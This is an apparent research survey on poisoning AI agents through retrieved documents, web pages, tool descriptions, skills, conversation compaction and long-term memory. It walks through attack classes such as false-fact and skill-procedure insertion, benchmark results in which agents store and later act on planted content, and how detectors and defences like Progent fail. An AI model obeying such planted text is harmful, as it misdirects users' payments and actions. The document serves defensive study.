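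The system retrieved five passages per question, the same number the attackers had planted, so the attack is less surprising than "five passages among millions" makes it sound. In the first question set, about 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, so the model usually read several passages that agreed with one another and few or none that disagreed. Success fell when Zou and colleagues increased $k$, the number of passages retrieved, and genuine passages entered the context. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, criticises this kind of test for leaving out the harder question of whether a system can reason about conflicting evidence. Still, PoisonedRAG showed that a few planted passages can crowd out everything else on a narrow question, however large the collection.

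### One false document among honest ones

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one passage per question. Korn then tested its attack, CorruptRAG, on four systems that all used GPT-5-mini. The standard system retrieved ten passages and answered from them. The second was an agent that could search repeatedly. The third gave each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model and had the copies debate. The fourth, a recursive system, wrote code to search and compare about 2,600 passages on the topic.

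Korn used 921 questions for which the retriever normally found a passage with the right answer. The planted passage was either a plain wrong statement or a CorruptRAG text, which is also written to discredit the sources that support the right answer. The rates below cover questions that the system answered correctly without an attack and for which it received the planted passage when attacked.

| System | Fooled by a plain wrong passage | Fooled by CorruptRAG |
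|---|---|---|
| Standard retrieval | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Searching agent | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive search | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Since the model was the same throughout, the differences come from how the application found and presented its material. The recursive system may have done well simply because it read so many unpoisoned passages, and Korn's design can't separate that from better reasoning. Even without an attack, the debate system often failed to settle on an answer and got only 56.6% of questions right, compared with about 92% for the other three.

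Extra reading helps only if some of it contradicts the false claim. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) placed one agent that spread made-up claims in a group with five honest ones. The background pages in its simulated web never mentioned the invented people and things, which is probably why showing the agents ten search results instead of three made almost no difference to how often they accepted the claims. The print shop's account number is a similar case, because the firm may keep it in only one file and no model will have learned a small supplier's bank details in training. By contrast, the answers to Korn's questions are in Wikipedia, so GPT-5-mini may have learned many of them already.

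High success rates in other recent studies need some discounting. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 61–91% with one false document per question, but it used small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) and small collections (115 to about 9,100 genuine passages). *Confundo* (2026) notes that many attacks fail when the planted document is long enough to be split into passages, because splitting can separate the parts that make it effective.

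Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without a defence. The defences stopped some attacks but also introduced the attacker's answer in cases where it had not appeared without them. An overall attack success rate does not show this, because the new failures partly cancel out the prevented ones.

### False pages on the open web

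An agent that searches the web reads pages that nobody has vetted. Chen and colleagues gave 13 models 44 requests for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the ten search results with fabricated ones. A single source posing as an authoritative institution got its product recommended in 14.2% of cases. The rate was 24.8% with three sources of different kinds that appeared to agree independently, and 37.2% with three that cited one another.

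Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product, while GPT-5.4 mini recommended it in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. Adding more distinct sources made the attack stronger, but repeating the same source did not.

Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker's pages would appear in the search results, which is hard to arrange with a new website. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found it easier to add text to a page that agents already read. They studied three open systems that search the web many times and write a report with citations. Pages that the public can edit or comment on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17–23% of what these systems retrieved. The same few pages kept recurring, and one system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group of product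 comparisons.

Researchers intercepted an AI agent's search results and added as few as 13 words to the short extract from one page, without changing the live web. When the altered extract reached the agent, 38–51% of the reports mentioned the product or business it promoted. When the agent received a whole Reddit thread and the planted text made up at most 4% of it, 30–53% of the reports did. In a separate test with 460 questions about dietary supplements, 10% of reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

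The researchers could not test OpenAI's or Google's research products this way, because those companies run the searches on their own servers. But after an early version of the paper became public, several online communities reported finding content intended to manipulate AI answers and changed how they moderate posts.

### Tools, skills, project files and conversations

Retrieved documents are the best-studied route into the prompt layer, but there are others. Through most of these, attackers have mainly planted instructions or ordinary malware, and there is less evidence about false claims.

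An agent chooses its tools partly by reading their descriptions. The security company Invariant Labs introduced the term "tool poisoning" for descriptions with hidden instructions, which are a form of prompt injection. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, also includes descriptions that present a tool as preferred or more secure than its rivals. If the claim is false, an agent trying to do its job properly may choose the attacker's tool. Success rates from other kinds of attack don't reliably apply to tool descriptions. When *MCPTox* (2025) moved existing indirect injections into tool descriptions, their success rate dropped sharply.

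Skills are add-on packages that teach an agent a task, usually with a file of plain-language instructions and sometimes code. In February 2026, a campaign called ClawHavoc put fake productivity skills into ClawHub, a public registry, to install password-stealing software. *SkillGate* (2026) reports 1,184 malicious packages, while *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's count of more than 800. Both put the share at roughly 20% of the registry, so the counts may come from different times.

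Broader surveys find much lower rates. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) collected 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries and confirmed 400, including 262 in three registries that said they ran security checks. Both are minimum counts because they include only confirmed cases. In the 157 malicious skills from the first survey, 84.2% of the security flaws were in the plain-language file and only 8.5% were in program code, so a scanner that checks only code would miss most of them.

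An attacker can also poison what an agent reads about a skill before the agent installs it. In a small test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated skills in 17 of 18 cases when several fake sources endorsed them. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a real agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases with no planted material.

Coding agents read rule files, such as CLAUDE.md, as guidance. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes planting text in such a file so that the agent imports a software package chosen by the attacker. The agent still writes the program the developer asked for, but the program depends on the attacker's code.

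Settings files, by contrast, control the software around the model. In February 2026, Check Point Research disclosed flaws in Claude Code that let a malicious project run commands at startup, before the user had agreed to trust it, or divert the agent's traffic and login tokens to the attacker. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), Anthropic has patched the flaws. As in context poisoning, the attacker edits a file in the project, but these attacks don't mislead the model, so even a model with perfect judgement would not have prevented them.

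Earlier turns of a conversation stay in the context, so a false statement made near the start can affect everything that follows. MITRE's *Thread*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, warns that planted instructions may affect several users if they share a thread. False statements could do the same. For example, one person in a group chat could misstate a supplier's details, and the assistant could rely on them when a colleague asks for a payment the next day. The entry does not measure how often false statements have this effect. Compaction can make the problem worse if the summary keeps the claim but omits who made it.

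### OWASP's combined category

OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software-security risks, released a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. The sixth entry, ASI06, is Memory and Context Poisoning. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises it as poisoning retrieval stores, memory or context windows to plant false knowledge, bias the agent's reasoning or trigger hidden behaviour.

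OWASP groups these attacks together because the planted material persists. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) gives an example from Cisco's research on Claude Code. A developer opened an outside project and approved the agent's suggestion to install some missing packages. Malicious content from the installation reached the agent's stored memory and global configuration, and from there the system prompt, so it could influence later sessions on unrelated projects. Anthropic has since stopped Claude Code from putting user memories in the system prompt.

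Context poisoning is easier to distinguish from memory manipulation by who wrote the stored content than by whether the content persists, because a false web page can mislead an agent once without ever being stored. A false document that an outsider puts in a retrieval store is still outside material, and an investigator may be able to trace it to an account or a website and delete it. If the agent reads the document and saves a note about it, the note is the agent's own work. It may not mention the source, and it remains after the document is deleted. Attacks that target such notes are called memory manipulation. A company still has good reason to review all its stored content together, because all of it persists.

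Some attacks combine the categories. Microsoft (2026) found many real attempts to plant lasting recommendations through "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. In its example, a finance chief clicks a button that carries a hidden instruction, and the assistant stores in its memory that a particular company is the best cloud provider to recommend. The instruction is a prompt injection and the recommendation is slanted, but the attack lasts because of memory manipulation.

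Other organisations use the terms differently. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers memory and conversation threads, while its separate *RAG Poisoning* entry covers planted documents, whether they contain false information or instructions. A company that compares incident reports should check which definition each report uses.

### Misinformation, marketing and slant

Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because its search had turned up an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Nobody had planted the joke to mislead anyone, so this was ordinary misinformation, but it can do the same harm to the user as an attack. Korn's tests used the plain wrong passage to represent mistakes of this kind, such as an outdated policy left in a company's files. It fooled the standard system about half the time when retrieved. Checking important facts against a second source protects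 against both honest errors and attacks, though an attacker may be able to alter the second source as well.

Search-engine manipulation concerns the first of Zou and colleagues' two conditions. Businesses have long paid specialists to raise their websites in search results, and some now do the same for AI-generated answers. A restaurant that rewrites its menu page so that agents find it more easily is not poisoning context if the menu is accurate, but posting invented reviews under other people's names is poisoning, even if few agents find them.

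A page that is slanted but true is the hardest case. Suppose the print shop's website lists its awards and leaves out its late deliveries. Readers expect that from a company's own site, and an agent that can see whose site it is can allow for the bias. If the owner plants the same text in the firm's files as an independent comparison of suppliers, every sentence may still be true, but this is context poisoning because the agent is deceived about who wrote the text and why, and so gives it too much weight. The agreeing sources in the tests by Chen and colleagues worked in a similar way. Even if each had been accurate about the product, the agent would still have mistaken one attacker's opinion for the independent judgement of three sources.

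## How an attacker's text gets into an agent's memory

Suppose the print shop's email mentions a new bank account. The invoice assistant correctly pays this month's bill to the account on the supplier list, but then saves a note that the print shop has changed banks. When the office manager asks for another payment a month later, the email is no longer in the context but the note is, so the assistant may send the money to the new account.

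This is memory manipulation, because the agent stored the attacker's content and loaded it in a later session. The attacker has to reach the agent only once. The agent writes the entry itself, as it would any other note, so nobody has to break into the memory store. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, O'Flaherty (2026) quotes David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia, who says the attack "goes after what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards".

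### Facts, experiences and procedures

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the environment, such as a note that the bookkeeper wants a copy of every paid invoice. Experience memory records what the agent did and how it turned out, for instance that a payment to the print shop bounced until the agent added a reference number. Procedural memory holds steps the agent can load and follow, such as a routine for paying any supplier.

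Dash and colleagues consider procedural memory the higher-impact target because it directly controls what the agent does. A false fact about the print shop's account misdirects only payments to the print shop, while a bad step in the general routine affects every supplier. The types overlap in practice. A note that the office manager never wants to approve the print shop's invoices is worded as a fact about the user but acts as an instruction.

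### What the attacker needs

Dash and colleagues describe an agent's memory as a triple

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, W, R)$$

where $S$ is the store, $W$ is a write function that turns the current context into an update to the store, and $R$ is a retrieval function that takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. The input to $W$ is the context, so anything the agent has read can affect what it saves.

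An attacker needs the agent to write something to memory, needs that entry to contain the attacker's content, and needs a later session to load the entry and rely on it. The print shop's attempt could fail at any of these points. The assistant might save nothing, or save only that an invoice arrived, or save the account number and never load it when making a payment. The chance that the whole attack works is therefore a product:

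$$P(\text{works}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{loaded} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{loaded})$$

Studies often report only one or two of these factors as the "attack success rate". *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack called InjecMEM succeeded 76.6% of the time when the agent had retrieved the planted entry, but 35.6% of the time overall.

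Whether an agent loads a memory entry depends heavily on the subject of the new conversation. In *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), a separate model selected the relevant memories. It selected planted entries about the user's preferences and beliefs in 90–95% of conversations on a related subject and in 3–8% of the others. A false note about the print shop's bank account will usually load when someone asks to pay the print shop, the only time the attacker needs it.

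### Four ways to write a memory

Dash and colleagues identify four write channels, which differ in what triggers the write and what determines the content.

The simplest channel is an explicit instruction to remember something. The office manager uses it legitimately when asking the assistant to remember that the bookkeeper wants copies. The print shop's email can contain the same kind of request, such as to record that its invoices never need approval. If the assistant complies, this is a prompt injection whose goal is a saved note.

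An agent can also save things under a standing policy. Developers often tell it in the system prompt to keep whatever the model judges relevant or important. The invoice assistant reads that the print shop has changed banks, judges this useful for future payments and saves it, although the email didn't tell it to save anything. The new account number fits the policy whether it is real or false. Dash and colleagues found a vague policy of this kind in OpenClaw.

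An attacker's text can also enter memory through compaction, because some agents save the summary of the compacted history to long-term memory. At the end of the month, the assistant works through dozens of emails, and several from the print shop mention the new account. When the application compacts this history, the summary may include the account number because it came up so often.

Finally, some agents turn past tasks into reusable procedures. Suppose the print shop's email directs the assistant to a web page to confirm the shop's bank details, and the payment then goes through. The assistant saves the steps, including the visit to that page, as its routine for paying invoices. Some agents also revise their routines after each use and treat any step that caused no error as sound, so the harmful step can become harder to remove over time.

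An attacker's text can explicitly tell the agent what to save. If the agent is instead following a standing memory policy, compacting its context or saving a procedure, the model chooses what to write, so the attacker's text may contain no command for a filter to find. Dash and colleagues add that typical agents store what the model chooses without checking it.

The model can also change a claim when saving it. Lin and colleagues describe tests in which agents sometimes recorded a claim more confidently than the user had stated it. An email saying that the print shop might change banks could become a note that the shop has changed banks.

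### How compaction loses track of the source

Compaction also affects agents that have no memory feature. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested how nine open-source coding agents summarise planted text that falsely claims the user's approval. Five of them convert the conversation to plain text before summarising it, and their summaries attributed the planted approval to the user in 87–100% of attempts. The other four keep each message's role in a separate field, and their summaries never did so. Those summaries often kept the planted text, but described it as part of a document.

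Most of these tests ran the agents' real summarising prompts in test software rather than in the complete products. Still, the sharp split suggests an ordinary software defect that developers can fix without a better model.

Coding agents usually use the summary to continue the same session and don't put it in permanent storage, but other products do store it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a web page to plant instructions in the session summary of an Amazon Bedrock agent, which then stored them in long-term memory.

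A summary that attributes its claims correctly can still be mistaken for the user's own words. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software put the model-written summary back into the conversation as a user message. This is compatible with Codex being among the four agents that did well in Dabirsiaghi's test. A Codex summary may correctly attribute a claim to a document, but a program that treats user messages as the user's own words will treat the whole summary that way.

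Progent, the defence that allows only tool calls that fit a generated policy, is such a program. Fei and colleagues had it generate a new policy for each request, because the agent completed 68% of later tasks that way and only 12% with a single policy per session. In one example, a banking agent read a transaction record containing an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent refused the payment. The session was then compacted. The summary listed the blocked payment as unfinished work, and Progent's next policy permitted it.

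Another of their tests resembles the invoice example. The user said whom to pay, a notice gave a different account as plain information, and the user then asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent worked from the summary, its policy allowed payment to the notice's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. It never allowed that payment when it worked from the user's own words.

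Leading models usually flagged planted instructions while summarising, but rarely flagged planted data. Fei and colleagues explain this with a theorem about systems that see only text and have no independent record of who wrote it. Let $p_L$ be the probability that such a system permits an action based on a genuine record, and $p_A$ the probability that it permits the action when an attacker wrote the record. Then

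$$p_L - p_A \leq \text{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

where $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart they are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. A bank notice that gives orders to an AI model looks unlike a genuine one, so a system can accept real notices and refuse that one. A false account number in the usual format can bring the distance down to zero, and the system then has to accept forged notices exactly as often as real ones.

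Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about the forged travel approval covers the case where the distance is zero. A better summarising model is still subject to the bound. In the rent example, a reliable record that the account number came from a notice, not from the user, would have been enough.

Planted text can also make a summary more likely to omit a safety rule, according to *Governance Decay* (2026).

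### Six classes of attack

Dash and colleagues group attacks by the weakness they exploit:

- **Explicit command insertion:** the planted text tells the agent to save something.
- **Conditional command insertion:** the planted text tells the agent to save something once the user gives a routine reply, so that the user appears to have agreed.
- **Salience-driven compaction poisoning:** the attacker repeats a claim so that it seems important enough to keep in a summary.
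- **Policy-conformant fact injection:** the attacker presents a falsehood as the kind of fact that the agent has standing orders to save.
- **False precedent insertion:** the attacker invents a past success, which the agent stores as experience.
- **Skill-procedure insertion:** the attacker gets a harmful step into a task that the agent then saves as a procedure.

They call the command and compaction attacks "strong-signal" because the planted text contains markers a detector could pick up, such as an order to remember something. False facts, false precedents and harmful procedures are "weak-signal" because they read like legitimate material.

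### What MPBench measured

To compare these attacks, Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench, with 3,240 cases. In each case, an agent does an ordinary task, such as handling an email or reading a file, and the material contains planted text. After the session, a second model checks whether any entry in the agent's memory matches what the attacker wanted stored. In a new session, a user asks about a related subject, and the second model checks whether the agent's response reflects the planted entry.

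The two open-source agents tested, OpenClaw and HERMES, ran with default settings and the same model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The "later effect" columns include only cases in which the agent had stored the content.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later effect | HERMES: stored | HERMES: later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
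| Compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| False fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Harmful procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Attacks succeeded from start to finish about 5% of the time on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results. For false facts, the success rate on OpenClaw was about 1 in 200 attempts.

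Since both agents ran the same model, the gap comes from the software around it. HERMES has a more permissive policy on what to save, and its compaction threshold of 2,200 characters is easy to reach. The policy matters most for false facts, which HERMES stored almost eight times as often as OpenClaw. HERMES also copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so the agent reads a planted entry without having to search for it. OpenClaw loads memories only when the agent calls a search tool.

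Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve memory more freely are easier to poison. Two agents are weak evidence for a general rule, but the explanation is plausible because it matches how each one works. An agent that rarely reads its memory also gets less use out of its true notes, a loss that MPBench did not measure.

The division into strong and weak signals predicts storage less well than one might expect. OpenClaw stored explicit commands less often than false precedents, perhaps because developers have trained models to resist plain orders to remember something.

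The study has other limits besides testing only one model. For email, Slack and web browsing, the testers put the planted text in a labelled block beside the user's request and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. A real agent would have fetched the text itself, often without such a warning. Another language model wrote the cases from templates, so nobody revised an attack after seeing it fail.

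### Other models and memory systems

Pulipaka and colleagues tested six newer models on 700 combinations of a document and an attacker's goal, using payloads refined by trial and error. With a memory tool that the model controlled, GPT-5.5 stored false memories about the user's preferences or beliefs in 99.8% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 64.2%. For memories meant to change the agent's later actions, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%.

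The rates for both models fell when a separate program monitored the conversation and selected what to save. For preferences and beliefs, they were 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and 13.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 also stored less when the researchers ran it in a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. The risk depends on both the model and the software, so a rate measured in one product is a poor guide to the rate in another that uses the same model.

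At the other extreme, some systems save nearly everything. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent planted emails and calendar invitations to agents built on five published memory systems, testing each system with four models. These agents process every incoming message and write it to memory in some form, whether or not the user has asked for anything. They stored the attacker's content about 98% of the time, and the stored content changed their later behaviour in about 60% of tests.

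When an agent saves content automatically, the attacker hardly has to influence its decision about what to save. Of the five systems, only Mem0 and ExpeL sometimes failed to store the attacker's content, because they rewrite messages before saving them and the attacker's point could get lost. Rewriting can also lose details from honest messages, and it was not a security measure.

### Four detectors

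Many developers might expect existing prompt injection detectors to catch these attacks, since the planted text arrives by the same routes as a prompt injection. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors on MPBench's attacks and on harmless material.

| Detector | Caught, strong signal | Caught, weak signal | Harmless material flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
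| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model as its judge, did best by a wide margin. It caught 84.44% of payloads with explicit markers, but only 42.50% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. DataFilter flagged harmless material more often than it flagged attacks.

Dash and colleagues then retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory attacks. PIGuard's detection rate for weak-signal payloads rose from 18.34% to 46.66%, and CommandSans's rose from 28.34% to 43.33%. PromptArmor's stayed at about 42%, and it got worse at catching strong-signal payloads. The researchers conclude that the weakness is structural, because a detector has nothing to recognise in a payload that looks like legitimate content.

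All three detectors stayed below half after retraining, despite their different designs. PIGuard's improvement shows that training data was part of the problem, and one round of retraining can't rule out a better detector. But the theorem by Fei and colleagues gives a reason to expect a limit, because a detector that sees only the print shop's email can't check the account number in it.

### Earlier attacks that assumed more access

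The first research on poisoned memory assumed more powerful attackers. In *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker can add entries directly to the agent's memory or knowledge base and can inspect the encoder the agent uses to search it. The user's request must also contain a particular trigger phrase. Under these conditions, with fewer than 0.1% of the entries planted by the attacker, the agent retrieved planted entries in 82% of tests, and the full attack succeeded in 63%.

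The result showed that very few entries can be enough. The assumption about the encoder mattered little, because phrases tuned on one encoder also worked on others. The other conditions are harder to meet, since an outsider can't normally edit an agent's memory or make the office manager type a chosen phrase. The attack is closer to context poisoning because the attacker rather than the agent writes the entries.

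*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that requires no direct access to the agent's memory. The attacker only sends requests and reads the replies, as an ordinary user would. The agent keeps records of past requests and uses similar ones as examples when handling new requests. In a medical test, the attacker's requests led the agent to store records that treated one patient's data as if it were filed under another patient's number. A later question about the first patient could then return the second patient's prescriptions.

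Across three agents, the attacker's requests produced the intended record 98.2% of the time, and 76.8% of later requests by other users went wrong in the way the attacker planned. The attack works because all of an agent's users share one memory. The print shop can't send requests to the invoice assistant as a user, so it couldn't use MINJA unless the firm opened the assistant to its suppliers. Dong and colleagues reply that shared memory is common, and that an attacker could hijack a user's account if memory isn't shared. Torres and colleagues still consider both kinds of attack impractical, so they turned to emails and invitations.

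Genuine records can crowd out false ones. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, MINJA's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical dataset, but stayed above 80% on another and on a shopping task. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared an empty memory with one that already held six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient. With the genuine records, the success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% on GPT-4o mini and from 52.94% to zero on Llama 3.1 8B.

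That study used one pair of patients and two small models, so the exact figures mean little. On Llama, the agent still accepted almost every planted record, which suggests that the genuine records kept the agent from using the false ones but not from storing them. By the same reasoning, an invoice assistant with records of two years of payments to the print shop's old account should be safer than a new assistant. But a long history may offer much less protection against a false update, such as a note that the print shop has changed banks, because the note also explains why the older records differ.

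## What a poisoned memory does in later sessions

The invoice assistant's false note about the print shop's bank account does no harm until the office manager asks for another payment to the shop, and the attacker does nothing more in the meantime. The session that produced the note ended with an ordinary message, so an output filter had nothing to flag.

The later session can look ordinary too. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an agent reads an imported note with an instruction to name a firm called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and saves this as a default rule. When the user asks for a routine summary in a new session, the agent names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. The user has little reason to check this one changed detail.

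Websites have long had a similar problem, called stored cross-site scripting. An attacker saves malicious code on a site, for instance in a comment, and the code runs in the browser of anyone who later opens the page. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws this comparison and calls the agent version "cross-session stored prompt injection".

### Persistence and propagation

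A planted memory can reach a later session through persistence, where the agent reloads the entry it wrote in the planting session, or through propagation, where it loads a newer entry derived from that one. Suppose the assistant pays the print shop at the new account and records the payment. The record is accurate, but the memory store now has two entries with the attacker's account number, and the second looks like a precedent. If the office manager finds the original note and deletes it, the assistant can still take the number from the payment record.

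Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured both persistence and propagation in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark from November 2026. They compared the memory store before and after the planting session to identify the original poisoned entries. They then classified every later session in which the agent loaded poisoned content as persistence only, propagation only or both. With A-MEM, a memory system that saves each session as a note and links related notes, 60.28% of these sessions showed persistence only, 8.01% showed propagation only and 31.71% showed both.

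In about 40% of those sessions, deleting only the original entry would not have stopped the agent from loading poisoned content. The figure was 38% for Memora and 18–23% for the other three systems tested. The benchmark never copies loaded memories back into the store, so the new entries came from elsewhere. An agent may act on a planted entry and save a record of what it did, or the memory system may rewrite older notes when new material arrives.

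### One planted text and many later tasks

The benchmark has 155 trajectories, each a sequence of 3 to 60 sessions. Each session is one task, such as creating a calendar event or refunding a payment, in one of four settings: an office workspace, travel, banking and Slack. Every session starts with a fresh context containing the user's request and whatever the memory system retrieves for it. Afterward, the memory system processes a record of the session.

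In the main test, the attacker's text appears once, in a tool result in the first session. The attacker has a fixed goal for each setting, such as a $10 transfer to a particular account in banking or a recommendation of a particular hotel in travel.

Yang and colleagues use two measures of later effects, both of which leave out the planting session. Suppose there are $N$ trajectories. In trajectory $j$, let $n_j$ be the number of tasks after the planting session and $a_j$ the number of those tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Behavioural reach is the share of trajectories in which this happens at least once:

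$$\text{BR} = \frac{\text{number of trajectories with } a_j \geq 1}{N}$$

Task-level behavioural reach is the share of all later tasks in which the agent carries out the goal:

$$\text{BRT} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_N}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_N}$$

The results for A-MEM show how the measures differ across the 93 trajectories that stay within one setting, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna running both the agent and the memory system. The attack succeeded in the planting session 25.27% of the time. The memory system stored some form of the planted text in 98.92% of trajectories and loaded it in 89.84% of later tasks. When the text was loaded, the agent carried out the attacker's goal 23.39% of the time. The agent therefore carried out the goal in 21.02% of all later tasks, which is the task-level reach, and in at least one later task in 45.70% of trajectories.

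The rise from 25.27% to 45.70% came from giving the attack more chances to succeed. A trajectory had between seven and eight later tasks on average. A single later task was slightly less likely to go wrong than the task in the planting session, so the rise doesn't mean that the planted text became more persuasive in memory. In at least a fifth of the trajectories, the agent did not carry out the attacker's goal when it first read the text but did so later. A test that ended with the first session would have counted these as failed attacks.

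The effects were also clustered. The attack reached fewer than half of the trajectories, but it would have reached about three-quarters if every later task had carried an independent 21% risk.

| Memory system | What it stores | Success in planting session | Planted text loaded in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 25.27% | 89.84% | 21.02% | 45.70% |
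| Memora | Facts linked to session records | 23.12% | 86.18% | 20.38% | 38.71% |
| Graphiti | A graph of things and their relations | 23.12% | 33.43% | 7.76% | 24.73% |
| Letta | Several layers, one always loaded | 24.19% | 64.88% | 15.30% | 16.67% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 20.97% | 56.70% | 7.90% | 14.52% |

The success rates in the planting session are similar, so most of the later variation comes from how each system handles memory. Graphiti stored the planted text almost every time, but its search returns short facts about how things are related, and these often left the text out. In Memora, a search that finds a harmless fact can still retrieve the planted text, because the system also loads the full session record behind that fact. Mem0 stored the text in only 60.75% of trajectories, probably because it rewrites each session as a list of facts.

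Letta's last two figures are nearly equal, which suggests that the attack affected either almost all of a trajectory's later tasks or none of them. This is probably because Letta loads a small block of core memory in every session, so planted text that gets into the block is always present.

Tuned payloads did better on all five systems, reaching between 30% and 71% of trajectories. The same payloads also worked on three other models, though unevenly. With Letta, they affected 46.26% of later tasks on GPT-5.6 Luna and 4.94% on GPT-5.4 mini. Graphiti had the lowest rate on every model, while A-MEM and Memora were consistently among the more vulnerable.

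### What a long history changes

An agent that has worked for a year has far more in its memory than one that has just started. To test the effect of this difference, Yang and colleagues took 31 trajectories that mix all four settings and ran them twice, once with an empty memory and once with a memory that already held about 48 harmless conversations, with roughly 500 messages in total.

| Memory system | Trajectories affected, empty memory | Trajectories affected, long history | Later tasks affected, empty memory | Later tasks affected, long history |
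|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46.77% | 31.45% | 8.24% | 4.66% |
| Memora | 60.48% | 45.16% | 8.44% | 5.32% |
| Graphiti | 25.00% | 12.90% | 2.73% | 1.54% |
| Letta | 37.90% | 0% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 32.26% | 21.77% | 6.43% | 2.58% |

The history weakened the attack on every system, mainly by taking the planted text's place in the context. A-MEM loaded the planted text in 38% of later tasks, down from 70% without the history, but once the text was loaded, the agent acted on it about as often as before. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which genuine patient records displaced false ones. The protection varied between systems. Letta had been one of the more vulnerable systems and became unaffected, while the attack still reached nearly half of Memora's trajectories.

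The per-task rates are low partly because many of the tasks had nothing to do with the attacker's goal. In runs that began with an empty memory, A-MEM's agent carried out the goal in 22.34% of tasks from the same setting as the goal and 3.54% of the others. The higher rate matters more to the firm with the invoice assistant, since the attacker only cares about payments.

The share of tasks affected also fell on four of the systems as more sessions passed after the poisoned memory was planted. On Letta it stayed at about 15%, even after more than 30 sessions.

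Users had few signs that anything was wrong. In the runs with a long history, poisoning barely reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, although A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 got worse at answering questions about the harmless conversations.

The attacker's goals in this benchmark were mostly conspicuous actions, such as sending a fixed message to a particular address. A false account number changes a detail of a legitimate action without adding another action, so an attack that uses one may work differently.

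### False facts work better than false preferences

Xie and colleagues compared the two directly in June 2026. They built 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance for an agent similar to OpenClaw. In the first session, the agent receives the attacker's text and may save something. The testers then end the session, keep only what the agent stored, and start a new session with a harmless request.

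Across five models, the agent stored the attacker's content in 77.4% of attempts. It loaded 86.3% of what it had stored and acted on 64.6% of what it had loaded. Overall, 41.9% of attempts succeeded from start to finish.

In the shopping cases, GLM-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B had similar overall rates (34.6% and 28.4%) but failed at different points. GLM-5.1 stored only 37.0% of the planted content but acted on all of it that was loaded. Llama stored 96.3% and acted on 39.6% of what was loaded. A developer would therefore gain most by controlling how the agent uses its memories if it runs on GLM-5.1, and what it saves if it runs on Llama.

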